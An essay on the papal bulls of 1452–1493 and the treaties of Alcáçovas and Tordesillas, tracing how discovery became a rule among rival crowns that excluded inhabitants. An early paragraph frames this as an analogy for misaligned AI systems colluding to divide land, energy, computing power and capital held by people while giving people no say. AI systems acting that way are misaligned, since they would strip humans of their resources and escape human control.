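# Papal Bulls, the Treaty of Tordesillas and Discovery as a Rule Among Rival Claimants

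## Castile, Portugal and the Atlantic before 1493

The doctrine of discovery is a rule by which European crowns decided which of them could claim lands overseas. The first recognised claimant to find a land gained a right to it against other recognised claimants, though people already lived in most of the lands at issue. A claimant is a crown, state or company that asserts a right to territory against others of its kind. The rule grew out of letters that popes wrote for the kings of Portugal and Castile in the fifteenth century, and out of treaties between the two crowns. The best known are the papal letters of 1493, which followed Columbus's first voyage, and the Treaty of Tordesillas of 1494, in which Portugal and Castile agreed on a line through the Atlantic.

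Claims to a coast involve two kinds of rights. The first holds between rival claimants. If Portugal has the sole right to trade on a coast, Castile must keep its ships away. The second would hold between a claimant and the people already living on that coast and governing it, and would decide whether they may keep their land or turn the traders back. A rule can settle the first kind in great detail and give the inhabitants no standing at all, so two crowns may respect a boundary for generations while each does as it likes to the people on its own side.

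How did rivals who trusted each other so little come to follow such a rule, and what made them keep or break it? A similar question arises about artificial intelligence. Suppose that several misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals other than those their developers intended, sought the land, energy, computing power and capital that people now hold. Could they divide these resources by a rule that binds them in their dealings with one another and gives people no part in it?

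### The Canaries, Guinea and the way to Asia

Portugal and Castile, the largest of the kingdoms that later made up Spain, were neighbours with ports on the Atlantic. Davenport (1917), in *European Treaties bearing on the History of the United States*, traces their overseas quarrels back to the Canary Islands, off the coast of Morocco, which Europeans had rediscovered in the late thirteenth century. In 1344 Luis de la Cerda, an admiral of France descended from a Castilian king, told Pope Clement VI that he wished to make the islands Christian, and Clement made him their prince. The kings of Portugal and Castile both claimed the islands, but they set their claims aside and promised to help him. Luis never took possession. The two crowns resumed their quarrel, and successive popes alternately favoured one and the other. The dispute reached the Council of Basel, a general assembly of the Church,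 in 1435 and was still unresolved forty years later.

The second quarrel was over Africa and its lucrative trade. Portugal took the Moroccan port of Ceuta in 1415 and then sent caravels, small fast ships, southward along the coast. In 1441 Portuguese captains brought back the first slaves and gold dust from beyond Cape Bojador, in what is now Western Sahara. Europeans loosely called the West African coast farther south Guinea, and the Venetian Cadamosto wrote of its trade that "from no traffic in the world could the like [gain] be had". Castile claimed Guinea, as it did the Canaries, by inheritance from the Visigothic kings, who ruled Spain before the Muslim conquest of the eighth century and had supposedly possessed both places. The Castilian kings also taxed merchandise from Guinea.

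Asia was a more distant hope. According to a papal letter of 1455, Prince Henry of Portugal, later called the Navigator, wanted to open the sea as far as "the Indians who are said to worship the name of Christ", so that they might join the war against the Muslims. EGO's *The bull Romanus Pontifex 1455*, an entry in an online history of Europe, describes the letter as charging Portugal with the search for an alternative route to India. That may be too definite, because historians have disputed, as Davenport notes, whether a similar phrase in a letter of 1456 meant the people of India or the subjects of Prester John, a legendary Christian king whom Europeans of the time placed in Ethiopia. On either reading, the African coast was the only sea route east that Europeans were then exploring.

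### Why a king wanted a papal bull

A papal bull is a formal letter from the pope, named after the *bulla*, the lead seal that hung from it. Modrow and Smith explain in *The Papal Bull Inter Caetera of May 4, 1493* that a bull usually takes its title from its opening words. Quite different bulls of 1456 and 1493 therefore share the name *Inter caetera* ("among other things").

An incident in 1454 illustrates what a king could gain from a papal bull. A Portuguese captain seized an Andalusian ship near Cadiz on its way home from Guinea. The king of Castile claimed the "conquest" of Guinea and of Barbary, the North African coast, as his own. He demanded the crew, ship and cargo, and threatened war unless Portugal gave up the conquest. Alfonso V of Portugal replied that it was certainly Portuguese and urged Castile to keep the peace until they had established the truth, though no court had authority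 over both kings to decide the question.

The king of Castile died that July. His successor, Henry IV, was weak, and by August he was negotiating to marry Alfonso's sister. Davenport thinks Alfonso probably saw a good moment to settle the dispute and would naturally have looked to Rome for help. The pope was independent of both crowns. He could excommunicate people, cutting them off from the sacraments, or place a town under interdict, stopping most church services there. He also claimed authority over the trade itself. A Church council of 1179 had forbidden Christians to sell Muslims arms, iron or building timber, and some later popes had forbidden all commerce with unbelievers, so a king who wanted to trade in Guinea with a clear conscience needed a papal licence anyway.

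Church lawyers had disagreed for two centuries about whether a pope could give away the lands of non-Christians. Innocent IV, a lawyer who was pope from 1243 to 1254, held that unbelievers could lawfully own property and govern themselves, because God had made these things for all rational creatures, not only Christians. Christians therefore could not take a people's land merely because the people were not Christian. But Innocent allowed a pope to authorise force against unbelievers who broke natural law or refused to admit missionaries. His pupil Henry of Segusio, known as Hostiensis, argued that all lordship had passed from unbelievers to the faithful with the coming of Christ, so unbelievers who did not acknowledge the Church's authority had no right to rule. The two positions differed less in practice than in theory, since Innocent's exceptions could justify many wars. Both also left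 Christians to judge whether the inhabitants' title was good.

### The grants of 1452 and 1455

Pope Nicholas V's first grant to Portugal is closer to Hostiensis's position. In *Dum diversas*, of 18 June 1452, he gave Alfonso power to invade and subdue "all Saracens and pagans whatsoever" (Saracens were Muslims), to take their kingdoms and goods, and "to reduce their persons to perpetual slavery". They were liable to this because they were unbelievers and, in the language of the grant, enemies of Christ. However, Nicholas named no region and reserved none to Portugal against Castile, so the grant left open what the two crowns owed each other.

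He closed that gap in *Romanus pontifex*, of 8 January 1455. (Some lists give 1454, because the papal year then usually began on 25 March.) Nicholas confirmed the earlier grant and applied it to Ceuta and to the coast from Capes Bojador and Nao through all Guinea and beyond. He declared that the right of conquest there belonged to Alfonso, his successors and Prince Henry, "and not to any others". They could make laws, levy tribute and trade with the inhabitants in anything except arms, iron tools, rope, ships and building timber. All other Christians, including kings and emperors, needed a Portuguese licence to trade there or to sail or fish in those seas. According to Davenport, this was apparently the first time that a pope had given Portugal exclusive rights over a large region.

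Nicholas gave his reasons at length. Strangers might come out of greed or malice and strengthen the inhabitants as enemies of Portugal by selling them iron and weapons or teaching them navigation. The strangers would also quarrel with Alfonso, which would lead to wars between Christians. Nicholas added that he was acting on his own initiative and not at Alfonso's request, but this was a formula that need not be taken literally, and Davenport has no doubt that Alfonso had asked.

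The penalties show that the rule was meant for other Christians. Individuals who broke it incurred excommunication, and towns incurred the interdict. Neither could obtain release without first compensating the Portuguese crown or coming to terms with it, so the crown had a say in when the punishment ended. At Portugal's request, the archbishop of Lisbon and the bishops of Silves and Ceuta had to denounce offenders in church on Sundays and feast days, when the crowd was large. All this took effect two months after the bull, or a copy, was posted on the doors of the church at Lisbon. Excommunication could frighten a merchant of Seville, but it meant nothing to a ruler on the Guinea coast, whom Nicholas treated as someone to conquer, convert or trade with. Nicholas made no provision for telling that ruler about the grant or hearing his objections.

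A year later, on 13 March 1456, Pope Calixtus III confirmed all this in the first *Inter caetera*. He also gave the Order of Christ, a Portuguese military order that Henry governed, authority over church affairs in the conquered lands "all the way to the Indians". The historian William Henry Scott, whom Modrow and Smith quote, read this as granting Portugal the right of conquest as far as Asia. But the phrase occurs in a clause about power "in ecclesiastical matters only", so it supports a territorial claim less strongly than Scott's summary suggests.

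### War, a treaty and another bull

Castile did not accept the grant of 1455. In 1475 Alfonso invaded Castile and became betrothed to Joanna, Queen Isabella's rival for the Castilian throne, and Castilian ships took advantage of the war to trade vigorously with Guinea. Isabella and her husband Ferdinand declared that the kings of Spain had always held the right of conquest there. But the pope's penalties still concerned them, and before the war ended they instructed their ambassadors in Rome to obtain permission for themselves and their licensees to trade in Guinea without incurring excommunication.

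The two crowns made peace at Alcáçovas, in Portugal, on 4 September 1479, and this time they divided the Atlantic themselves. Portugal kept the trade, lands and gold mines of Guinea, together with Madeira, the Azores, the Cape Verde Islands and any islands yet to be found "from the Canary Islands down toward Guinea". It also kept the right to conquer the Moroccan kingdom of Fez. Castile got the Canaries. Ferdinand and Isabella promised to bar their own subjects, and any foreigners who fitted out ships in Castilian ports, from sailing to Guinea. A party that broke the peace would owe the other 300,000 gold *doblas*. The negotiators also swore on behalf of their sovereigns that the sovereigns would not ask the pope to release them from the oath, or make use of a release he granted unasked.

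During the war the Portuguese had helped the Canary Islanders to fight the Castilians, but the Treaty of Alcáçovas ended that alliance. Portugal gave up its claim to all the Canaries, "acquired or to be acquired", including islands that Castile had still to conquer. The islanders took no part in the negotiation and had no rights under the treaty. Both crowns treated a future conquest as something one of them could already own against the other.

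To enforce its rights, Portugal resorted to violence. In April 1480 Alfonso ordered his captains to capture any foreign ship they met within the treaty limits and throw the crew into the sea. Portugal then appealed to Rome again, and on 21 June 1481 Pope Sixtus IV issued *Aeterni regis*, which confirmed the bulls of 1455 and 1456 and reproduced the treaty's article on Guinea and the islands. If Castile broke the treaty, it would now offend the pope as well as Portugal.

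Scott wrote that Sixtus "granted what had already been decided by naval artillery", a line that Modrow and Smith also quote. The order of events supports this view, since the bull came two years after the war and the treaty. Yet Portugal thought the confirmation worth having, and England also treated papal permission as useful. In 1482 the new Portuguese king, John II, asked Edward IV of England to stop his subjects from sailing to Guinea. At about the same time, Edward was petitioning the pope to let Englishmen trade anywhere in Africa. As well as relying on documents, John protected the trade with a fort at Elmina, on the Gold Coast, built by an expedition he had sent out in 1481.

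### Columbus at Lisbon

On 4 March 1493 Christopher Columbus, returning from his first voyage in the service of Castile, took shelter from a storm in the mouth of the Tagus, near Lisbon. Five days later John II received him. The Portuguese chronicler Ruy de Pina wrote that the king was annoyed because he believed Columbus had made his discovery "within the seas and bounds of his lordship of Guinea", and because Columbus exaggerated. According to Columbus's own journal, John said he understood the treaty with Castile to give this conquest to him. Columbus answered that he had not seen the treaty and knew only that his sovereigns had ordered him not to go to Elmina or any other port in Guinea, and that this order had been proclaimed in every port of Andalusia.

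John's claim had some basis in the Treaty of Alcáçovas, in which Castile had promised not to disturb Portugal in Guinea "or in any other islands, coasts, or lands, discovered or to be discovered". Read alone, those words could make the whole ocean Portuguese. Scott took much this view, and held that Ferdinand broke his oath and defied excommunication by sending Columbus out at all. But the same article goes on to describe the islands still to be found as those from the Canaries "down toward Guinea". Columbus's islands lay farther south than the Canaries and thousands of kilometres to the west, so they were John's if "down" meant anywhere south of the Canaries, but not if it meant along the African coast. Ferdinand and Isabella had evidently chosen the second reading before Columbus sailed, since Guinea was the only place they had told him to avoid. The men who drafted the article in 1479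 had been thinking of Africa, and no clause settled who owned the west.

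## How the papal bulls of 1493 created a claim

Castile and John each read the Treaty of Alcáçovas as giving them the new islands. Without waiting to argue the point with him, Ferdinand and Isabella asked the pope for a grant of their own, and by the end of September 1493 they had obtained four bulls.

### The request

On 30 March, before Columbus had reached their court at Barcelona, the two sovereigns wrote to congratulate him as admiral of the Ocean Sea and governor of the islands he had found. They must have written to their agents in Rome at about the same time, because papal clerks were already working on a bull for them in April. John first sent an envoy, Ruy de Sande, on 5 April to ask whether Columbus meant to explore southward or keep to the west.

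Rodrigo Borgia, a native of Valencia, which Ferdinand ruled, had become Pope Alexander VI the previous August. Ferdinand had let him collect Spanish bishoprics and had made Borgia's eldest son duke of Gandía. When that son died, his brother Juan got both the duchy and the dead man's fiancée, a cousin of Ferdinand. Alexander also had a political reason to be generous. On 25 April he had joined an alliance with Milan and Venice against the king of Naples, and he was worried that this would offend Spain. When his secretary sent the first bull to the papal envoy in Spain on 17 May, the secretary told the envoy to stress how hard the pope was working to please the sovereigns.

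Alexander nevertheless wrote that he was acting "of our own accord, not at your instance", much as Nicholas V had in 1455. But in August Ferdinand and Isabella privately reminded Columbus that they had applied to Rome for a bull, and they sent him a copy of it.

### Four bulls in five months

| Bull | Date on the document | When the clerks processed it | What Alexander added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Inter caetera* | 3 May | April | A grant of the lands found and yet to be found in the west |
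| Second *Inter caetera* | 4 May | June | A line in the Atlantic, and the south as well as the west |
| *Eximiae devotionis* | 3 May | July | A fuller grant of the privileges that Portugal had in Africa |
| *Dudum siquidem* | 26 September | September | The east and India, and the cancellation of unused earlier grants |

In *The Bull Inter Caetera* of 3 May, Alexander gave Castile the lands that its envoys had discovered and would discover, provided no Christian owner had ever held them. Once Castilian envoys had found a land, others could go there only with a Castilian licence. He also gave Ferdinand and Isabella the same privileges in these lands that earlier popes had given the kings of Portugal in Africa, "as if they were inserted word for word".

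He added that he was not taking away any right that a Christian prince had acquired. Modrow and Smith think he wanted to avoid breaching the treaty and the bull of 1481, which could have led to open conflict with Portugal. But they point out that the result could hardly satisfy Castile, because Portugal was far better placed to win a race to the west. The ban covered only lands that Castilians had already found, so John's captains were free to look for others.

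The two crowns began talks before the end of May, from which Ferdinand and Isabella learned how much of the southern ocean John meant to keep. Columbus was planning to sail south and pressed for a better bull. Alexander VI issued one, *The Bull Inter Caetera*, dated 4 May. He kept most of the earlier wording, added praise of Columbus, and replaced the passage on Portuguese privileges with a north-south demarcation line in the Atlantic, beyond which everything went to Castile. *Eximiae devotionis* then restored the omitted privileges.

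The line was probably Columbus's idea. In a letter to him on 5 September, the sovereigns mentioned the line he had told them should be in the pope's bull. On 28 May they had claimed the ocean from a line running through the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, both Portuguese. The new bull put the line a hundred leagues farther west. (A league was a sailors' unit of distance whose length was disputed.) Some historians have suggested he chose the distance because he had noticed changes in the compass needle, the sea and the air at about that point on his voyage, but there is little evidence for this.

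*Dudum siquidem* came out of the same correspondence. In the September letter the sovereigns mentioned a rumour of very rich lands between the line and southern Africa, and asked Columbus, who hoped to reach Asia before the Portuguese, whether the bull needed amending. On 26 September Alexander extended the grant to lands that Castilians might reach by sailing west or south, even if those lands lay in the east or belonged to India. He also cancelled earlier grants of the same regions to other kings, princes and religious orders unless the holders had taken actual possession, and having sailed there once did not count. Portuguese ships had rounded the Cape of Good Hope in 1488 but had not yet reached India, so the cancellation was evidently aimed at Portugal.

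### Why the date of 4 May is false

The second *Inter caetera* is dated one day after the first, but the papal clerks' notes at the foot of each document suggest a longer gap. The clerks usually noted the month in which they began processing a bull, and the officers responsible signed it. The bull of 3 May has the month "April" and the name of B. Capotius, who assessed the scribes' fees from April to June. The bull of 4 May has "June" and the name of A. de Mucciarellis, who signed in place of Capotius. This fits the diary of the papal master of ceremonies, which records that Capotius was ill in early June. *Eximiae devotionis* has "July" and the name of the officer for the next quarter. The clerks also copied the three bulls into the papal registers in this order.

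The letters between Rome and Spain also suggest that the second bull was written well after the first. On 28 May the sovereigns claimed the ocean from a line through the islands, which they are unlikely to have done if they already held a bull with a different line. A notary at Barcelona made a certified copy of the second bull on 19 July, and the sovereigns did not send Columbus a copy until 4 August. Modrow and Smith likewise conclude that Alexander's staff probably wrote the second bull months after the first.

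No surviving document explains the false date. It would have made the line look like part of the original grant and older than the talks with Portugal that prompted it.

### What the bull of 4 May contained

Alexander began with his reasons, praising Ferdinand and Isabella for conquering Granada, the last Muslim kingdom in Spain. He said that Columbus had found "very many peoples living in peace". He had heard that they went unclothed, ate no meat, believed in one God, the Creator, and seemed ready to become Catholics. He also mentioned gold and spices, and a fort that Columbus had built and garrisoned on one of the main islands.

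He then gave Castile all islands and mainlands "found and to be found, discovered and to be discovered" beyond the line. Castile therefore had a claim to places that no European had seen, and another country could not defeat that claim by reaching them first. The grant included the "dominions, cities, camps, places, and villages" of these lands and made the sovereigns and their heirs lords there with "full and free power, authority, and jurisdiction of every kind". It had no end date and applied whether the lands lay toward India or in any other direction.

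In return, Alexander commanded the sovereigns to send learned and God-fearing men to teach the inhabitants the Catholic faith. In Davenport's English translation of the bull, he wants barbarous nations "brought to the faith". Modrow and Smith prefer "bringing them *back* to the faith", because the Latin verb, *reducere*, implies a return. If they are right, Alexander may have thought the inhabitants had strayed from a faith they ought to have had, which would make it easier to justify authority over them.

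Alexander forbade everyone else to go beyond the line "for the purpose of trade or any other reason" without a Castilian licence. In the first version he had addressed this ban to people of every rank, and in the second he added "even imperial and royal". Offenders incurred excommunication automatically, without a trial or sentence. Neglecting the duty to convert the inhabitants carried no such penalty, though Alexander threatened anyone who infringed any part of the bull with the wrath of God and of Saints Peter and Paul. A king who sent soldiers but no priests would have broken a command, but no clause in the grant would have taken the land from him.

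The pope also made the bull easy to show to rivals by giving copies the same force as the original if they had a notary's signature and a church official's seal. Ferdinand and Isabella told Columbus to carry his copy and show it wherever he went.

### Whose possession counted

The grant excluded only land "in the actual possession of any Christian king or prince" up to Christmas 1492, the day the year 1493 began in the calendar Alexander used. This exception was a membership test, a condition that decides whose possession counts under a rule. English monarchs later used a version of it in their own grants.

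Alexander's grant covered lands that already had rulers, and its mention of cities and dominions shows that he expected there to be some. An island where Portugal had held a fort at Christmas 1492 would have stayed outside the grant, but an island with a non-Christian king and a capital city fell inside it, and Castile received the city too. Read literally, the grant included the empire of the Great Khan, the ruler of China whom Columbus had hoped to visit, because it extended toward India.

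The inhabitants could not pass the test later by converting, even though conversion was the stated purpose of the enterprise. A ruler baptized in 1493 would still not have been a Christian prince at Christmas 1492, so his baptism would have done nothing to protect his title. Alexander wrote in the same document that the inhabitants believed in one God, but that belief did not protect their title either.

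The test excluded the inhabitants, who possessed the land, because they were not Christians, but it excluded Portugal for lack of possession. John was a Christian king, and earlier popes had promised him lands that his captains had yet to reach. In the first *Inter caetera* Alexander had preserved any "right acquired by any Christian prince", and John could have argued that this covered his right to lands he did not yet occupy. In the second, Alexander preserved only the rights of a prince "in actual possession" by Christmas. John had no fort or settlement in the west at that date, so the exception no longer helped him, and any land he occupied afterwards would not qualify.

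### What had Alexander given?

Lawyers and historians have argued ever since about the legal effect of these clauses. The plainest reading is that Alexander made a gift of sovereignty. He used the words "give, grant, and assign" and claimed to act by the authority of God. The Castilian crown read the bulls this way when it suited. In 1513 the royal jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios relied on the papal gift in a document that ordered the inhabitants to submit. This reading assumes that a pope had power over the lands of unbelievers, which Hostiensis had taught and Innocent IV had partly denied.

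The twentieth-century scholar E. Staedler argued that the papacy regarded the grant of 1493 as a feudal investiture, in which a lord grants land to a vassal who then holds it from him. Alexander wrote "we invest you" in the first *Inter caetera*, but the second omitted the language of investiture, probably because Ferdinand and Isabella did not want to look like the pope's vassals. In 1497 they described themselves as recognising no superior in temporal matters. Luis Weckmann, a Mexican historian, traced the bulls to an older papal claim to own all islands, based on the Donation of Constantine, a forged document in which a Roman emperor gave the popes his western lands. But papal letters about islands seldom refer to the Donation, and there is proof for only some islands that popes collected dues on the ground that they owned them.

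Others have read the bulls primarily as a commission to convert the inhabitants, with political powers granted as a means to that end. Bartolomé de las Casas, the Dominican friar who campaigned against the abuse of the inhabitants, held that Castile had received supreme authority in order to spread the faith, and that native rulers kept their own lordship under it. Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, went further in a 1539 lecture and denied that the pope could give away the lands, because his power was spiritual and he was not the temporal lord of the world. But Vitoria thought a pope could entrust the preaching to Spain alone and bar other Christians from the lands, even for trade, if that helped the mission.

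A fourth view is that Castile already had a claim through Columbus's landing and his fort, and that Alexander only confirmed it. The Belgian jurist Ernest Nys came close to this in 1896, when he argued that the bulls conferred no sovereignty. This view would explain why Alexander mentioned the fort's garrison. But one fort could not support a claim to every undiscovered land beyond a line from pole to pole. The sovereigns had only the bull as a basis for claiming those lands, and their efforts to have it rewritten suggest that they knew this.

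Alexander addressed all four bulls to Ferdinand and Isabella alone, and with each major revision he moved further towards what they wanted. The documents therefore do not support the older view of him as a peacemaker. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius believed that the two crowns had chosen him as arbitrator, and the historian Ludwig Pastor praised him for settling a difficult boundary dispute. Alexander also granted Portugal nothing, although popular accounts often say that he gave it everything east of the line. John had only what he had already held there, and after September he had rather less.

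The wording best fits a gift of sovereignty, though that does not settle whether Alexander had the power to make one. A Portuguese captain had to stay away whether Castile was a sovereign, a vassal or the pope's chosen missionary, so the difference mattered mainly to the inhabitants. Under the views of Las Casas and Vitoria, they kept their own rulers and property, at least in principle, whereas a gift of sovereignty made them subjects of a king they had never heard of. In March 2023 two Vatican departments repudiated the doctrine of discovery and, according to Catholic News Service's *Responding to Indigenous, Vatican disavows 'doctrine of discovery'*, conceded that the bulls "did not adequately reflect the equal dignity and rights" of Indigenous peoples.

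### Where the grant failed

Alexander described the line badly. He placed it a hundred leagues "towards the west and south" of "any of the islands" in the Azores and Cape Verde groups, but a line that runs from pole to pole cannot lie south of an island. The phrase was probably "towards the west and the Ocean Sea" at first, as in other bulls of that summer. Europeans thought of the Ocean Sea as lying mainly around the equator, and someone seems to have changed "the Ocean Sea" to "south" to suit Columbus's plans without noticing that this made the description impossible.

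The starting point was no clearer. The easternmost of the Azores is roughly due north of the westernmost Cape Verde island, with the rest of the Azores lying to the west and the rest of the Cape Verde Islands to the east. "Any of the islands" could therefore mean starting points more than eight degrees of longitude apart. Two pilots following Alexander's instructions honestly could have drawn lines about 900 kilometres apart at the latitude of Cape Verde, which is farther than the hundred leagues, or roughly 600 kilometres, that he had told them to measure.

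There was also no line dividing the other side of the world. Portugal's older grants ran eastward from Guinea with no stated end, and in *Dudum siquidem* Alexander allowed Castile to claim India from the opposite direction. He wrote that his grants held despite any earlier papal ruling, but John had no reason to think one pope's bull had more authority than another's. Each king could now produce a bull under which the other's sailors risked excommunication, and the next pope might change the terms again.

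John did not accept the line, but it is less clear why he failed to stop Alexander from enlarging the grant in September. One possible reason is that he needed the goodwill of Ferdinand and Isabella, because he was trying to have his illegitimate son Jorge recognised as his heir and married to a Spanish princess. He took the dispute to them instead of to Rome. Formal negotiations began on 18 August and had been under way for more than five weeks when Alexander issued *Dudum siquidem*.

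## How the Treaty of Tordesillas divided the claims

The talks at Barcelona ended without an agreement, and John's ambassadors went home to consult him. In November 1493 Ferdinand and Isabella sent two envoys to Lisbon, Garcia de Carvajal and Pedro de Ayala. A Portuguese chronicler later wrote that John looked at them with contempt and said the embassy lacked a head and feet, because he thought Carvajal stupid and Ayala was lame. Harrisse (1897), in *The Diplomatic History of America*, doubts the story, since the Aragonese historian Jerónimo Zurita recorded that the two sides settled on a line within a few days of the envoys' arrival.

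### What each crown wanted and could threaten

John cared most about reaching India, which Alexander's latest bull had opened to Castile. His ships needed room to sail in the Atlantic west of Africa, and Alexander's line left them little. Ferdinand and Isabella wanted to keep Columbus's islands and the western route to Asia. They also needed the right to cross water that Portugal regarded as its own, because every port in Castile lay east of any possible line.

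Each side could harm the other. According to Cartwright's *Treaty of Tordesillas* (2021), Portugal had the stronger navy, and in 1493 John began preparing a fleet under Francisco de Almeida to take the new islands. Ferdinand and Isabella had Alexander's bulls and the threat of excommunication. Columbus had also left in September on a second, much larger expedition, so Castilians would soon be living in places John claimed only on paper. But neither crown had a good reason to fight. The islands had so far yielded little wealth, and John wanted them less than he wanted India.

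Castile's sovereigns also saw little to lose in an Atlantic concession, because they thought they were giving up open sea. Harrisse points out that, as far as anyone in Castile knew, the new lands began with Hispaniola, more than 27 degrees of longitude west of the line that the two crowns eventually chose.

Some historians suspect that John already knew of land in the extra sea the treaty gave him. In 1500 Pedro Álvares Cabral, on his way to India with a Portuguese fleet, landed in Brazil on Portugal's side of the line. He landed so far south of the expected cape that these historians think he probably had orders to look for a coast the Portuguese already knew. However, the landing came six years after the treaty, and John had reason enough to want the extra sea without knowing of any land in it.

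### The terms

On 8 March 1494 John appointed Ruy de Sousa, Sousa's son João and Arias de Almadana to divide the ocean with Castile. They negotiated directly with Ferdinand and Isabella at Medina del Campo. The sovereigns named their own deputies on 5 June, only after the two sides had agreed on terms. Two days later the deputies signed the treaty at Tordesillas, a small town nearby.

Cartwright mentions a papal envoy who mediated, but Harrisse's account does not. The preamble also suggests a private bargain. In it the negotiators gave peace and the sovereigns' kinship as their reasons, and they wrote as though the question of a boundary were new, without mentioning Alexander's bulls or his line.

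Levesque (1992), in *The History of Micronesia*, prints the treaty's main clauses in English. The two crowns agreed on a straight line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands and 270 leagues farther west than Alexander's line. Lands that Portuguese ships had found or would find east of the line belonged to Portugal forever, and lands that Castilian ships found to the west belonged to Castile. Neither crown could send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer.

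If one crown's ships found land on the other's side of the line, the first crown had to hand it over to the second immediately. An island that a Castilian captain discovered east of the line, for example, belonged to Portugal. Between Castile and Portugal, it therefore no longer mattered who reached a place first.

The treaty allowed Castilian ships to cross Portugal's part of the ocean at any time, provided they sailed straight for their destination and left their course only in bad weather. Anything they found before crossing the line went to Portugal.

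The negotiators also had to allow for land that Columbus, who was still exploring, might already have found. They set a deadline of 20 June 1494, thirteen days after the signing. Land that Castilian ships found by then within the first 250 leagues from the Cape Verde Islands would go to Portugal. Land they found by then in the remaining 120 leagues would go to Castile, although it lay on Portugal's side of the line. After the deadline, the whole 370 leagues would be Portugal's. The clause had no effect because Columbus was in the West Indies, well beyond the line, but it shows that the two crowns were willing to divide a risk when neither knew which of them would benefit.

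The deputies swore on the cross to keep the treaty and promised, as at Alcáçovas, that their sovereigns would never ask the pope or any other churchman to release them from it. But they asked the pope to confirm the treaty by issuing bulls that repeated the agreement, and to impose his censures on anyone who broke it, according to the text in the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*.

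Ferdinand and Isabella ratified the treaty on 2 July and John on 5 September. Alexander died in 1503 without confirming it. Pope Julius II confirmed it on 24 January 1506, so for more than eleven years the two crowns had only each other's oaths to rely on. Harrisse thinks they wanted the confirmation mainly as protection against other Christian princes. This makes sense, because a king of France or England had sworn nothing at Tordesillas but could still incur a pope's penalties.

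### The voyage that never took place

The negotiators knew that the line, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, still had to be located at sea. They agreed that within ten months each crown would send one or two caravels to Gran Canaria, with equal numbers of pilots, astronomers and sailors. Some of the men from each side would travel in the other's ships so that each could observe the other's measurements. The ships would go on to the Cape Verde Islands and sail due west for 370 leagues to determine where the line lay. The experts would then sign a document that neither crown could later dispute. If the line crossed land, the two crowns would build a row of towers or other markers along it.

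Sailors of the time could work out their latitude from the height of the sun or the Pole Star. Longitude was harder. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time both at home and where he is can calculate how far east or west he has gone. But no clock kept good time at sea until the eighteenth century, so pilots had to estimate the distance from their speed and heading. Levesque remarks that the lawyers had given the navigators a task for which the science did not yet exist. Salinas (1997), in *Estado, Diplomacia y Cosmografía en el Renacimiento*, also blames technical difficulties for the failure to fix the line. Half a century after the treaty, Sebastian Cabot, the chief pilot of Spain, was still recommending a method of his own that, by Harrisse's reckoning, could have produced errors of sixty degrees.

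Even a successful voyage would have ended in open ocean, where there was nothing to mark. Other captains could not have told when they had reached the same meridian.

In August 1494 Ferdinand and Isabella wrote to Columbus that fixing the line seemed very difficult and asked him to come home and help, or to send his brother. No reply survives. Columbus probably disliked the treaty, because his contract entitled him to a share of the profits from lands he discovered for Castile, and moving the line west reduced the area he could profit from. In a legal settlement of 1498 and in his will, he still described the line as running a hundred leagues from the islands.

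In the spring of 1495 the two crowns postponed the voyage. Their experts were to meet on the border that July and agree on a method, and the ships would sail within ten months of either crown giving notice. The experts never met. The sovereigns drafted an order for Castilian charts to show the line in the meantime, but the mapmakers did not comply. Juan de la Cosa, who had sailed with Columbus, left it off his world map of 1500.

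### How far the line could move

To place the line on a map, a geographer needed to know which island to measure from and how many leagues were in a degree, but the negotiators had specified neither. Experts' estimates at the time ranged from about 14 to nearly 22 leagues per degree.

Latitude also matters. A degree of longitude is widest at the equator and narrows towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. The Cape Verde Islands lie at about 16° north, where the cosine is 0.961, so the calculation is:

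degrees west of the islands = 370 ÷ (leagues in a degree at the equator × 0.961)

Martín Fernández de Enciso, a Spanish geographer writing in 1518, counted 16⅔ leagues to a degree. That makes the distance 370 ÷ 16.02, or 23.1 degrees. Spain's experts in 1524 preferred 17½, which makes it 370 ÷ 16.82, or 22.0 degrees. According to Harrisse, the Cape Verde Islands extend from 25°25′ to 22°45′ west of Greenwich. Adding these starting points gives four possible lines:

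| Leagues in a degree | Measured from the westernmost island, Santo Antão | Measured from the easternmost island, Boa Vista |
|---|---|---|
| 16⅔ | 48.5° W | 45.8° W |
| 17½ | 47.4° W | 44.7° W |

The westernmost and easternmost lines are 3.8 degrees apart, or about 420 kilometres on the north coast of Brazil. The western line enters Brazil at Belém, near the mouth of the Amazon, and leaves near Paranaguá in the south. The eastern line enters just west of São Luís and leaves near Paraty, between Rio de Janeiro and Santos. The strip between them covers about a million square kilometres, roughly twice the area of modern Spain, and includes the site of São Paulo. The choice of island accounts for 2.7 of the 3.8 degrees, and the number of leagues accounts for the rest.

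These figures treat a league as a fraction of a degree, so they do not depend on the size of the earth. If a league is a fixed length, the size of the earth matters. At about 5.9 kilometres to the league, a common value for the Spanish sea league, 370 leagues come to 20.5 degrees. This puts the line at 45.9° W or 43.2° W, depending on which island it is measured from, and the second runs through Rio de Janeiro. Carlos Madrid reports in *Treaty of Tordesillas*, an entry in a Guam encyclopedia, that the Castilians argued for a shorter league of 4.18 kilometres. That length would have put the line no farther west than about 40° W and left Portugal only a strip of north-eastern Brazil.

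Geographers of the time made the same calculation with worse information. Jaime Ferrer, a Catalan whom Ferdinand and Isabella consulted in 1495, started from the middle of the islands and made 370 leagues equal to 18 degrees. Counted in degrees, that puts the line at about 42½° W. But Ferrer believed the earth to be about a fifth larger than it is, so his leagues cover more of the real globe than he supposed, and counted as a distance they reach 45°37′ W. Harrisse converted Ferrer's estimate and five others to positions on the real globe:

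| Estimate | Longitude of the line |
|---|---|
| Ferrer, 1495 | 45°37′ W |
| The Cantino map, copied at Lisbon, 1502 | 42°30′ W |
| Enciso, 1518 | 45°38′ W |
| Spain's experts at Badajoz, 1524 | 46°36′ W |
| Diego Ribeiro's Spanish charts, 1529 | 49°45′ W |
| The official Spanish chart, as described in the 1540s | 45°17′ W |

The two figures taken from surviving maps are less reliable than they look. Harrisse got 42°30′ from the Cantino map by comparing the coast on either side of the line with the real coast. The map's own scale gave him 57°30′, which he rejected because the mapmaker had evidently narrowed the Atlantic. Elsewhere in the book he gives a second figure for Ribeiro's charts, about 48°30′. Still, all but Ribeiro put the line east of both mouths of the Amazon. Modern writers also disagree. Levesque gives 44° to 48° W, Cartwright 46°30′ W, and Cook, in *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)*,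 48° to 49° W.

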